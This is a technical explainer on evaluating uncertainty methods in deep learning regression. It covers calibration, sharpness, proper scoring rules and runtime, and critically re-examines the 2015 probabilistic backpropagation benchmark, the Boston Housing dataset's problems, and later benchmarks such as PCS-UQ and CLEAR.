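# Comparing uncertainty methods in deep learning by calibration, accuracy and runtime

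## What is measured: error, calibration, sharpness and cost

A neural network that predicts a quantity, such as the strength of a concrete mix or tomorrow's wind speed, normally outputs one number per input. Uncertainty quantification adds an estimate of how far the true value may lie from that number. The most complete form of this estimate is a predictive distribution, which gives the possible outcomes for one input and their probabilities under the model. A classifier's predictive distribution is one probability for each class. In regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity, it is often a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a mean and a standard deviation. Many users see only a summary of the distribution, such as an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

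Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the example of a post office where a machine reads zip codes and could pass those with high uncertainty to a person. This works only if the uncertainty is right, which is harder to check than a prediction. Each input comes with one observed outcome, not the true distribution behind it, so there is usually no correct uncertainty to compare against (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*). Researchers therefore pool many predictions on held-out data, which is not used in training, and compare the stated probabilities with the observed outcomes.

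### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the observations themselves, such as from an imprecise sensor, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model produced the data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) sets out these definitions for deep learning and separates homoscedastic noise, which is the same for every input, from heteroscedastic noise, which varies with the input. Estimating distance from a photograph is a heteroscedastic problem because a textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a more confident estimate than a blank wall.

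Suppose several versions of a network each output a mean and a variance for the same input. Kendall and Gal's formula for the total predictive variance is then

total variance = average of the output variances + variance of the output means.

The first term represents noise and the second represents ignorance, since well-informed networks should agree. If five networks output means of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, each with a standard deviation of 2, the total variance is 4 + 0.4 = 4.4. Classifiers have a parallel formula based on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction, aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the individual predictions, and epistemic uncertainty as the difference.

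Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in trained networks than in theory. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers use each term for several distinct mathematical quantities, and that the entropy formula can be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews experiments in which aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task that in theory calls for epistemic estimates. Most benchmarks score the total predictive distribution, because an observed outcome can test it but can't show how much of the error came from noise and how much from what the model hadn't learned.

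### How the main methods work

The method that needs the least computation gives a network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/2σ², where y is the true value. The second term becomes large when the error is large but the variance is small. The first term rises with the variance, so the network cannot lower its loss by making every variance enormous. The network learns the variance without noise labels. Because it has only one set of weights, its variance does not reflect the possibility that another set would have fitted the data equally well.

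Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units in a network. Gal and Ghahramani kept dropout on at prediction time, ran each input through the network many times, and estimated uncertainty from the spread of the predictions plus a noise term. The method works on any existing network trained with dropout.

A deep ensemble is several networks trained from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks by default, each on the whole dataset and each predicting a mean and a variance, and averaged their predictive distributions. For convenience, they replaced the averaged distribution with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The epistemic part of the variance depends on disagreement between the networks, so it does not reveal a mistake that they all make.

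Bayesian neural networks put a probability distribution over the weights and average the predictions of all plausible weights. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, commonly an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters because each weight needs a mean and a spread. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead draws samples of the weights that converge on the exact distribution if it runs long enough. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that HMC is often called the "gold standard", but it requires a lot of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes spreading the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's specialised chips. Benchmarks mainly use HMC as a reference for approximations that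 need less computation.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions. Its kernel is a formula for how similar the outputs at two inputs should be, and it determines how quickly the uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long.

Quantile regression does not assume a Gaussian distribution and predicts chosen percentiles directly, for example the 2.5th and 97.5th for a 95% interval. Its training loss, the pinball loss, weights errors above and below the prediction unequally. For the 97.5th percentile, a true value one unit above the prediction adds 0.975 to the loss and a true value one unit below adds 0.025, which pushes the prediction up until only 2.5% of values exceed it.

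Conformal prediction can add intervals to any of these models. In the split version, a researcher sets some data aside, records the model's errors on them, and uses a high percentile of those errors as the half-width of every interval. With 99 set-aside errors, using the 95th smallest gives at least 95% coverage on average, whatever the model. The guarantee requires new data to be exchangeable with the set-aside data, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. It also applies only to the average over all inputs, so coverage in one region can be far lower.

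### Error, coverage and sharpness

Let a test set have n points with true values yᵢ, point predictions μᵢ and interval bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. Root-mean-square error measures point accuracy:

RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² ).

It ignores the uncertainty entirely. Coverage ignores almost everything else:

coverage = (number of points with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / n.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Coverage tests it at one level, for example by checking whether 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Full calibration requires the same agreement at every level. Coverage measured on a small test set is noisy. With 100 test points, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated 95% interval has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 92% could easily be due to chance.

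Sharpness is how narrow the intervals or distributions are, regardless of whether they are right. It is usually measured by the mean interval width, (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − lᵢ), or the typical predicted standard deviation. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, divide widths and errors by the range of the target so that datasets with different units can be compared. They also explain that coverage and width should be read together because an interval covering all possible numbers has perfect coverage but no information. A program can just as easily achieve exactly the nominal coverage of 95% without using the data, by outputting an interval wide enough for any value on 95% of inputs and a zero-width interval on the rest.

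For classifiers the standard calibration measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts predictions into groups by confidence, meaning the probability given to the predicted class, and compares each group's average confidence with the share it got right:

ECE = Σ (group size / n) × absolute gap between accuracy and confidence.

If a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. Like coverage, ECE can be perfect even when the predictions are uninformative. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class 10% on every input has an ECE of zero but is right one time in ten.

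Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration in neural networks worsened even as classification error fell. Its preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not affect accuracy, because the top-ranked class stays the same. Readers therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model has been temperature-scaled. Regression has its own calibration measures and recalibration methods, and different measures can rank the same models differently.

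### Scores that reward the true distribution

Proper scoring rules are a stricter tool. A scoring rule turns a predictive distribution and an observed outcome into one number. It is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Sign conventions differ. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, but most recent work treats them as penalties to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

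The most common one in deep learning is the test log-likelihood,

(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the predictive density for point i. Higher is better. Its negative, the NLL, is a penalty. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, when the mean is correct and the true noise has standard deviation σ, the expected NLL is

½ log(2πs²) + σ²/2s².

Its derivative with respect to s is 1/s − σ²/s³, which is zero only at s = σ, so the expected score is lowest when the predicted standard deviation equals the true one, as propriety requires. If s is below σ, the second term of the score rises by more than the first falls, and if s is above σ, the first rises by more than the second falls.

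The NLL is computed from a density, which, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so the NLL can be negative. Its level also depends on the target's units. Changing a target from metres to centimetres adds log 100, about 4.6, to every model's NLL. Differences between models on one dataset stay the same, but an NLL averaged across datasets means little, so Lawal and colleagues report it per dataset. The NLL also penalises confident mistakes heavily. A prediction that misses by ten units with a stated standard deviation of 1 has an NLL of about 51, and a few such points can decide a comparison.

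The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is gentler. It takes the predictive cumulative distribution F, which gives the probability of a value at or below z, and compares it with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value:

CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz.

The result is in the target's units, and for a point prediction it equals the absolute error. The same ten-unit miss gives a score of about 9.4.

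The interval score, also called the Winkler score, uses only the two ends of a predicted interval and the true value. For a 95% interval, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. The factor of 40 is 2/α, where α = 0.05 is the allowed share of misses. An interval from 10 to 18 scores 8 if the true value is 15 and 48 if it is 19. Classifiers can be scored with the log-likelihood of the true class or the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted class probabilities and the outcome, coded 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. Both of these scores are proper, unlike ECE.

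Propriety determines only which forecast should rank first. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score. This matters for comparing trained networks, since all of them are imperfect forecasters.

### Four models of the same data

In this example, the target's overall distribution is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. Its mean depends on the inputs, and the noise around that mean has a standard deviation of 2. Three Gaussian models predict this mean correctly and output standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4. A fourth ignores the inputs and always outputs the target's overall mean and standard deviation. The expected results follow from the formulas above.

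| Model | Stated standard deviation | RMSE | Coverage of 95% interval | Interval width | NLL | Interval score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 1 | 2 | 67% | 3.9 | 2.92 | 17.8 | 1.22 |
| Correct | 2 | 2 | 95% | 7.8 | 2.11 | 9.4 | 1.13 |
| Too wide | 4 | 2 | nearly 100% | 15.7 | 2.43 | 15.7 | 1.31 |
| Ignores inputs | 5 | 5 | 95% | 19.6 | 3.03 | 23.4 | 2.82 |

RMSE does not distinguish between the first three models. Coverage reveals the narrow model's fault, but it is the same for the model that ignores the inputs as for the correct one. Judged by width alone, the narrow model would rank best, even though its intervals miss a third of the time.

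All three scores are proper, so they rank the correct model first. NLL and the interval score rank the wide model above the narrow one, while CRPS reverses that order because it penalizes confident misses less. Both rankings are valid. An operator for whom a surprise would be disastrous should probably prefer the wide model, while one who pays for every unit of unneeded safety margin may prefer the narrow one.

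Models with similar NLL can also have different faults. The narrow model scores 2.92 and the model that ignores the inputs scores 3.03. The narrow model predicts the mean as well as possible, and doubling its standard deviations would make it correct. The other model is already calibrated, so rescaling its standard deviations cannot improve it; it needs to learn from the inputs. RMSE and coverage distinguish the two, since the narrow model has an RMSE of 2 and coverage of 67%, while the other has an RMSE of 5 and coverage of 95%.

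NLL mixes accuracy with calibration. If a model uses one standard deviation for all inputs, the best choice is its own RMSE, and its NLL is then log(RMSE) + 1.42. Halving the RMSE lowers the NLL by 0.69 with no improvement in calibration. Without the RMSE, a reader cannot tell whether a new method with a better NLL has better uncertainty estimates or only a better mean.

For such cases, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. That is, among calibrated forecasters, the one with the narrowest distributions is best. This principle gives the correct choice here, the second model over the fourth, since both are calibrated and the second's intervals are less than half as wide.

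Their demonstration used simulated weather. On each of 10,000 occasions, a state of the atmosphere was drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and an observation was then drawn from a Gaussian centred on that state, also with variance 1. An ideal forecaster was given the state. A "climatological" forecaster always issued the long-run distribution of observations, much like the fourth model above. Two more forecasters were given the state but added errors of their own. The standard calibration check of the time took the probability each forecaster had assigned to values at or below the observed one. Over many occasions, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. All four forecasters passed. The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.7% of observations, and the ideal forecaster's covered 90.0%. But the climatological intervals were wider, averaging 4.65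 against 3.29, and the climatological forecaster's CRPS was 0.78 against 0.56 for the ideal forecaster.

Choosing the sharpest calibrated method is only as reliable as the calibration test, however, and average coverage is a weak test because it can be correct even when the intervals fail at the times of highest uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods for producing 95% intervals on 100,000 steps of a simulated series whose noise level changed over time. All three sets of intervals contained between 94.98% and 95.08% of the values. The narrowest set, with an average width of 3.79, had an interval score of 10.64, compared with 9.55 for a method with an average width of 4.00 (lower is better). Its intervals shrank to nearly nothing when the series was most volatile, and higher coverage in calmer periods kept the average near 95%.

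It is reasonable to report point error, coverage or another calibration measure, interval width, and at least one proper score together. Practice is moving in this direction. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, reports seven kinds of proper score alongside RMSE and two other measures of point accuracy, and recommends choosing the score to suit the application.

### What a better score costs

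Runtime can refer to the time spent on tuning, training or prediction, and sometimes also to memory use. Tuning means trying out settings such as the learning rate, the network's width or the dropout rate, while training means fitting the final model. Prediction takes time for every new input. Memory is needed for the weights, plus the training data in the case of an exact Gaussian process. A five-member ensemble needs about five times as much computation for training and prediction as a single network, and about five times as much memory. Monte Carlo dropout trains and stores one network but runs it many times per prediction, which suits a laboratory analysing results overnight better than a vehicle that must react in milliseconds. Conformal prediction adds little computation but needs data for calibration. Lawal and colleagues hold back 20% of the training rows for this, so the underlying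 model learns from fewer examples.

Elapsed time also differs from total computation. Gal and Ghahramani observed that dropout's repeated passes can run at the same time, so prediction takes no longer than with ordinary dropout. This holds when the hardware has spare capacity, but the number of calculations and the electricity used still grow with the number of passes.

A comparison of uncertainty methods should include compute because several ways of using more of it improve the scores almost automatically. In an ensemble, the squared error of the averaged prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. If the true value is 12 and five networks predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, their squared errors average 4.4, while the squared error of their mean is 4. Log-likelihood obeys a similar inequality. The density an ensemble gives to the true value is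 the average of its members' densities, and the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. The full mixture therefore scores at least as well as its members do on average, even if their disagreement is no guide to where the model lacks knowledge. To show that a five-network ensemble estimates uncertainty better, and doesn't just benefit from averaging more networks, a study has to compare it with another method that also uses five times the compute of one network.

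Extra samples have the same effect. Gal and Ghahramani estimate dropout's log-likelihood as the logarithm of the density averaged over T passes. The expected value of this estimate rises with T, quickly at first and then slowly. Lawal and colleagues use 100 sampled networks for both dropout and variational inference. The *Theory Guide* of Lightning UQ Box, a software library that implements many of these methods, suggests 5 to 50 samples at prediction time for variational inference and 5 to 20 members for an ensemble. Two studies of the same method can therefore differ tenfold in the computation they use.

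Tuning is the easiest part of the computation to overlook, since the finished model doesn't show how much was done. If the default is among eight settings tried, the best of the eight will score at least as well as the default on the validation data. Lawal and colleagues tried eight settings for six of their 12 methods in each of 70 runs, so each of the six needs 630 fits, including the final fit in each run. If a study tunes its own method this way but runs the rivals at default settings, its results reflect the extra tuning as well as the method. The results also depend on the score used to choose the settings. Lawal and colleagues used the interval score for nearly every method, whereas minimising squared error would have favoured accurate means without regard to the quality of the intervals.

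## The 2015 regression protocol: ten public datasets, test error, likelihood and seconds

*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) compares three training methods on ten public datasets, with point error, test log-likelihood and running time in one table. Gal and Ghahramani, and later Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, tested their own methods on the same datasets, and the set-up became the usual regression test for uncertainty in deep learning. Hernández-Lobato and Adams had a narrower purpose. They wanted to show that their new method, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), could train a Bayesian neural network quickly and without tuning.

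In ordinary backpropagation each weight is a single number. The algorithm runs an input forward through the network, works backward to find how the error depends on each weight, and moves each weight by a step whose size the user has to choose. PBP instead gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. Its forward pass computes the mean and variance of every unit's output and treats each output as Gaussian. The last layer therefore gives a Gaussian prediction, and from it the log of the probability density of the observed target, log Z. The backward pass finds how log Z depends on each m and v, and the updates are

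new m = m + v × ∂log Z/∂m

new v = v − v² × [ (∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v ].

PBP uses each weight's variance in place of a step size, so uncertain weights change much more than well-determined ones. It also learns the noise level and the typical size of the weights from the data, so there is no learning rate or weight penalty to tune. Two simplifications affect its uncertainty estimates. PBP assumes the noise is the same for every input, and it treats the training rows as new observations on each pass, which can make the variances too small after many passes.

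### The experiment and its results

The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 units for the two largest datasets, Protein and Year. Each method made 40 passes over the training data and updated the weights after every row. Later work on dropout trained to convergence instead, which changed the ranking. Hernández-Lobato and Adams randomly split the rows into 90% for training and 10% for testing. They averaged the results over 20 such splits for most datasets, but used five for Protein and one for Year. They scaled inputs and targets to zero mean and unit variance on the training set, then converted the predictions back to the original units.

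The protocol compared PBP with ordinary backpropagation and an earlier form of variational inference. Both alternatives need a learning rate and a momentum setting, and backpropagation also needs a weight penalty. For every split, an automatic search tried 30 combinations of these settings and scored each on a fifth of the training data. The final fit used the best combination.

| Dataset | Rows | Inputs | RMSE: variational / backprop / PBP | Log-likelihood: variational / PBP | Seconds: variational / backprop / PBP |
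|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 506 | 13 | 4.320 / 3.228 / 3.014 | −2.903 / −2.574 | 1,035 / 677 / 13 |
| Energy | 768 | 8 | 2.646 / 1.098 / 1.804 | −2.391 / −2.042 | 2,011 / 675 / 19 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 9 | 4.842 / 4.539 / 4.732 | −2.992 / −2.973 | 7,691 / 4,831 / 485 |
| Year | 515,345 | 90 | 9.034 / 8.932 / 8.879 | −3.622 / −3.603 | 142,077 / 65,131 / 6,119 |

PBP had the lowest RMSE on six of the ten datasets and backpropagation on the other four. PBP's advantage was smaller than this count suggests, because backpropagation won by larger margins. On five of the datasets where PBP won, its lead was between 0.8 and 1.3 times the combined standard error of the two averages, which could easily be chance. The sixth, Year, has no standard error because it had only one split. Backpropagation's lead was about eight combined standard errors on Energy (1.098 against 1.804), six on Protein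 and four on Kin8nm, a dataset of simulated robot-arm movements.

Deeper networks changed the errors considerably. In the paper's supplement, a second hidden layer cut PBP's error on Energy to 0.903 and backpropagation's to 0.676. On Protein, four layers brought both methods' errors to about 3.97, an improvement several times as large as the one-layer gap between the two methods. The single small layer that later studies inherited from this protocol therefore falls short of the best a neural network can do on these datasets.

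PBP's log-likelihoods give little information beyond its RMSE. By the NLL formula given earlier, a Gaussian model with the same standard deviation for all inputs can score at best −(log RMSE + 1.42). With PBP's RMSE, this expression gives −2.973 on Protein and −3.603 on Year, which match PBP's reported scores to three decimals. On Boston it gives −2.52, slightly better than PBP's −2.574. PBP does not clearly beat this best constant-width score on any of the ten datasets.

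Backpropagation has no log-likelihood in the table because it outputs only a point prediction. One could easily have been computed by estimating a single standard deviation from held-out errors. On Energy, backpropagation's RMSE corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −1.51, far better than PBP's −2.042. The table therefore supports PBP over the older variational method, but not over an ordinary network with a constant standard deviation.

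A separate experiment in the paper gives better evidence that PBP's variances contain useful information. Hernández-Lobato and Adams trained a ten-unit network on 20 rows, then added nine more one at a time, either at random or by picking the row with the highest predictive variance. Because PBP's noise is constant, uncertainty about the weights adds most to the variance at that row. They repeated this 40 times. Choosing by variance gave a final RMSE of 4.06 on Yacht, against 5.39 for random choice, and 5.48 on Boston, against 6.72. HMC, the slow reference method, also improved on both. PBP improved little on Kin8nm and not at all on Naval, a dataset about the wear of ship turbines.

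### What the running times include

PBP was between 10 and 52 times as fast as backpropagation in total time. On Boston, PBP took 13 seconds and backpropagation took 677. But the backpropagation times include 30 tuning runs. Dividing them by 30 gives about 23 seconds per run for Boston, 161 for Protein (PBP took 485) and 2,170 for Year (PBP took 6,119). By this measure, backpropagation was faster on the six largest datasets and PBP on the four smallest.

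Dividing by 30 gives only a rough time per run. The tuning runs used only 80% of the training rows and a final fit followed them, so the total is closer to 25 full runs, or about 2,600 seconds each on Year, where backpropagation is still more than twice as fast as PBP. On the small datasets, dividing by 30 overstates the time per run, because Hernández-Lobato and Adams note that the search itself added considerable overhead. Yacht has less than a third as many rows as Concrete, yet backpropagation took 626 seconds on Yacht and 758 on Concrete. Most of that time can't have gone into processing rows, so PBP's apparent lead per run on small data may be an artefact of the search.

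None of this refutes the paper's claim about the time needed to get a usable model. PBP avoids the search, so someone who would otherwise try 30 settings saves at least 90% of the time. The claim is weaker for someone who already knows good settings. On Year, PBP takes about as long as three backpropagation runs, so trying one or two settings would be quicker. The timings also depend on the rule of updating after every row. Ordinary backpropagation can process rows in batches, which is much faster on modern hardware, but Hernández-Lobato and Adams left batches for PBP to future work.

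### Small tables and random splits

The ten datasets range from 308 rows (Yacht) to 515,345 (Year), and seven have fewer than 10,000. Year, where the task is to predict a song's release year, has 90 inputs, and the rest have between 4 and 16. Running many methods many times takes little compute at these sizes, which probably explains much of the protocol's popularity, but the sizes also limit what the protocol can detect.

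A Yacht test set has about 31 rows, so the measured coverage of a calibrated 95% interval has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 31), or 3.9 percentage points. Each row counts for 3.2 points, so the closest possible results to 95% are 93.5% and 96.8%. The standard error is about 3 points on Boston and 0.3 on Protein, which has about 4,570 test rows. The 2015 table did not report coverage, but later coverage measurements on these splits have these limits.

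Averaging over 20 splits reduces the standard error less than it seems to, because the splits overlap. If they were independent, the standard error for Yacht would fall to 0.9 points. But the 20 test sets of 31 rows contain 620 predictions for only 308 different rows, about two per row, and even 308 independent rows would give a standard error of 1.2 points. Any two training sets also share about 90% of their rows. The standard errors printed in tables of this kind are therefore probably too small, and a lead of one or two standard errors is weak evidence that a method is better.

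Random splits also make the task easier than it sounds. The 308 rows in *Yacht Hydrodynamics* (Gerritsma, Onnink and Versluis, 1981) come from experiments on 22 hull forms, an average of 14 rows per hull. Five inputs describe the hull and the sixth is the Froude number, a measure of speed. After a random split, nearly every hull in the test set is also in the training set at other speeds. A model can do well by interpolating between speeds, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on a new hull, the case a designer cares about.

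Concrete has a similar structure, since many of its rows are the same mix tested at different ages. Some rows are exact copies. One mix, with a strength of 35.3 after three days, appears four times in the Hugging Face version. When one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model is tested on a row it was trained on. Because of duplicates and near-duplicates, narrow intervals that would fail on new material score well. Lawal and colleagues address this by splitting such tables along a physical variable.

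### Why Boston Housing fell out of favour

Harrison and Rubinfeld assembled the Boston data in the 1970s to estimate how much households would pay for cleaner air, according to *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* from Fairlearn, a software project on fairness in machine learning. One of the 13 inputs, B, is 1000 × (share of Black residents − 0.63)². Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed that house prices fall as this share rises from a low level, because of white prejudice, and rise again when it is very high, because of segregation. They gave no evidence for this curve or for the turning point of 63%.

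The original share also cannot always be recovered from B, since shares of 53% and 73% both give B = 10. A later attempt to match the column to the census records failed for some of the points. Another input is the percentage of the population that is "lower status", defined by schooling and manual work. According to Fairlearn, a model's score on Boston depends partly on how well it reproduces these patterns, and deleting the two columns does not remove the patterns because other columns are correlated with the deleted ones.

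Users raised the issue with the developers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn in 2020. That October, Olivier Grisel told the project's mailing list, in *About the Boston housing prices dataset* (2020), that the library's examples and tests no longer used the data. The maintainers then deprecated the loading function in version 1.0 and set its removal for version 1.2. The function's documentation, *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, discourages any use except teaching about ethics in data science, and suggests housing data from California or Ames, Iowa, as replacements. Keras' *boston housing* page has a similar warning.

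These objections concern what the data encode, not how well they test uncertainty methods. Papers that follow the 2015 protocol often keep Boston because results on it remain comparable with one another. But a new study loses very little by leaving it out, since each test set has only about 51 rows.

### Successor collections

In 2026 S. Anzalone published uq-bench on Hugging Face, a collection of 20 regression tables for testing uncertainty methods. The tables have 768 to 53,940 rows and 4 to 1,037 inputs. The collection includes Concrete, Energy, Kin8nm, Naval, Power Plant and Protein from the ten 2015 datasets, but not Boston, Wine, Yacht or Year. Energy now has 10 inputs instead of 8, and Naval has 24 instead of 16, so scores from 2015 and uq-bench are not directly comparable.

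Anzalone assembled the collection from two benchmarks by Bin Yu's group at Berkeley. Each has 17 datasets, and 14 appear in both. The first benchmark comes from *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), where PCS stands for predictability, computability and stability. The method trains eight kinds of model, including linear regression, random forests and a small neural network, and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out rows. It refits that model on 1,000 bootstrap samples (random draws from the data with replacement) and uses the spread of the predictions as a provisional interval. It then multiplies every interval by the same factor, chosen to give 90% coverage on rows that the refitted models had not seen.

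PCS-UQ was compared with three forms of conformal prediction. Split conformal, described earlier, gives every interval the same width. Studentized conformal scales the width by a second model's estimate of the error. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap, like PCS-UQ, refits a model on many bootstrap samples, but it widens the intervals by about the same amount everywhere. Over ten random splits, all four methods had average coverage between 89% and 92% on every dataset, so the comparison depended on interval width. PCS-UQ's intervals were 10–20% narrower than those of split and Studentized conformal, and 5% narrower than those of the jackknife method.

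Agarwal and colleagues gave each rival method an advantage by using the underlying model with the narrowest average intervals on the test sets, which no user could know in advance. They were less generous to split and Studentized conformal, which trained on only half of the training rows and kept the other half for calibration. When Agarwal and colleagues raised the training share to 75%, PCS-UQ's advantage shrank but did not disappear. The 5% lead over the jackknife method, which also reuses all the rows, is probably the fairer estimate of what PCS-UQ adds on average.

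PCS-UQ's larger advantage was in coverage within subgroups. On a dataset of Miami house prices, all three rival methods fell short of 90% coverage for large houses, while PCS-UQ reached it by widening its intervals there. PCS-UQ adjusts intervals by multiplying their widths, which adds most to those that are already wide. When Agarwal and colleagues added a constant instead, PCS-UQ also fell short for houses above 2,850 square feet. On Power Plant, however, PCS-UQ slightly undercovered on hot days and the rival methods did not.

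Like the 2015 timings, these are incomplete, but in the opposite way. PCS-UQ took between 52 and 973 seconds to train, close to the jackknife method's times, and on the largest table it made its predictions in 12 seconds, against 57 for the jackknife. Agarwal and colleagues fixed the type of model in advance for this test, so the times exclude PCS-UQ's model-selection step. They also give no times for split conformal, which trains one model where PCS-UQ trains many. Training many models can take much longer. In their image-classification test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, PCS-UQ needed 350 minutes to produce sets of 3.7 candidate classes on average, while the best conformal method needed 2 minutes for sets of 6.5. A version of PCS-UQ that trains one network and perturbs it with dropout gave sets of 4.4 in 4 minutes, achieving most of the reduction in set size in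 about a hundredth of the time.

PCS-UQ measures only the disagreement between models and relies on its single factor to cover noise as well. This works poorly if noise and disagreement are large in different places. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give each source its own factor:

interval = prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric width + γ₂ × epistemic width).

CLEAR gets its epistemic width from a bootstrap ensemble like the one in PCS-UQ, and its aleatoric width from quantile regression on the ensemble's errors. It tries more than 4,000 values of the ratio γ₂/γ₁, sets γ₁ for each one to reach the target coverage on validation data, and keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss. Kendall and Gal's formula instead adds the two variances with equal weight.

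Azizi and colleagues tested 95% intervals on ten random splits of each dataset. To compare widths fairly, they rescaled every method's intervals to 95% coverage on the test set. CLEAR had the best results on 15 of the 17 datasets. The abstract reports that PCS-UQ's intervals were 17.5% wider than CLEAR's on average, and bootstrapped quantile regression's were 28.3% wider. But the strongest baseline, quantile regression fitted to the ensemble's errors, had intervals only 3% wider. Most of the improvement over ordinary quantile regression therefore came from fitting the errors rather than balancing the two kinds of uncertainty. Balancing still helped somewhat, because the strongest baseline's pinball loss, which penalizes misses as well as width, was 9.4% higher.

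A case study on house prices in Ames suggests that the two factors respond appropriately to the number of inputs and the amount of training data. With only two inputs, the epistemic part of the interval was 0.03 times the aleatoric part. With all 80 inputs, it was 7.7 times the aleatoric part, rising to 14 times with half the training data and 250 times with a fifth. Epistemic uncertainty should grow as data become scarce, but the exact figure of 250 means little because the chosen ratio in that case was 100, the highest value in the search.

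CLEAR also worked with neural networks. When it combined a deep ensemble with a network trained for quantile regression, its intervals were 28.6% narrower than the ensemble's and 13.4% narrower than the quantile network's. In the main experiments, Azizi and colleagues used the same validation rows to choose the ratio and to set the coverage. This loses the conformal guarantee, but coverage stayed near 95%. They recommend this version because it makes better use of scarce data, and they also describe one that keeps the guarantee by setting aside separate calibration rows. Their calibration sets all had at least 150 rows, and they warn that the two factors could overfit with fewer.

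## The 2018 rerun of dropout: how training time changed the ranking

Monte Carlo dropout soon achieved a better average log-likelihood than PBP on all ten of these datasets, and deep ensembles then beat dropout on eight. Such comparisons usually copy the older methods' results from earlier papers, whose networks may have had much less training. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) repeated the dropout experiment with longer training and better tuning. Dropout then beat several newer methods that had seemed to surpass it.

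### Dropout and deep ensembles on the 2015 datasets

Gal and Ghahramani put dropout into the small networks of the 2015 protocol, switching off only 5% or 0.5% of the units. Their model assumes the same noise variance for every input, and the precision τ is the inverse of that variance. An automatic search chose τ by validation log-likelihood, training each candidate for 40 passes over the data. They trained the final network for 400 passes because dropout converges slowly. On the Naval dataset, the search and final training together took 276 seconds per split, compared with 220 seconds for PBP. The final training took 95 of the 276 seconds.

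Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks for 40 passes each and copied the PBP and dropout results from the earlier papers. The table covers six of the ten datasets, with their NLL converted to log-likelihood.

| Dataset | RMSE: PBP / dropout / ensemble | Log-likelihood: PBP / dropout / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.01 / 2.97 / 3.28 | −2.57 / −2.46 / −2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.67 / 5.23 / 6.03 | −3.16 / −3.04 / −3.06 |
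| Energy | 1.80 / 1.66 / 2.09 | −2.04 / −1.99 / −1.38 |
| Protein | 4.73 / 4.36 / 4.71 | −2.97 / −2.89 / −2.83 |
| Yacht | 1.02 / 1.11 / 1.58 | −1.63 / −1.55 / −1.18 |
| Year | 8.88 / 8.85 / 8.89 | −3.60 / −3.59 / −3.35 |

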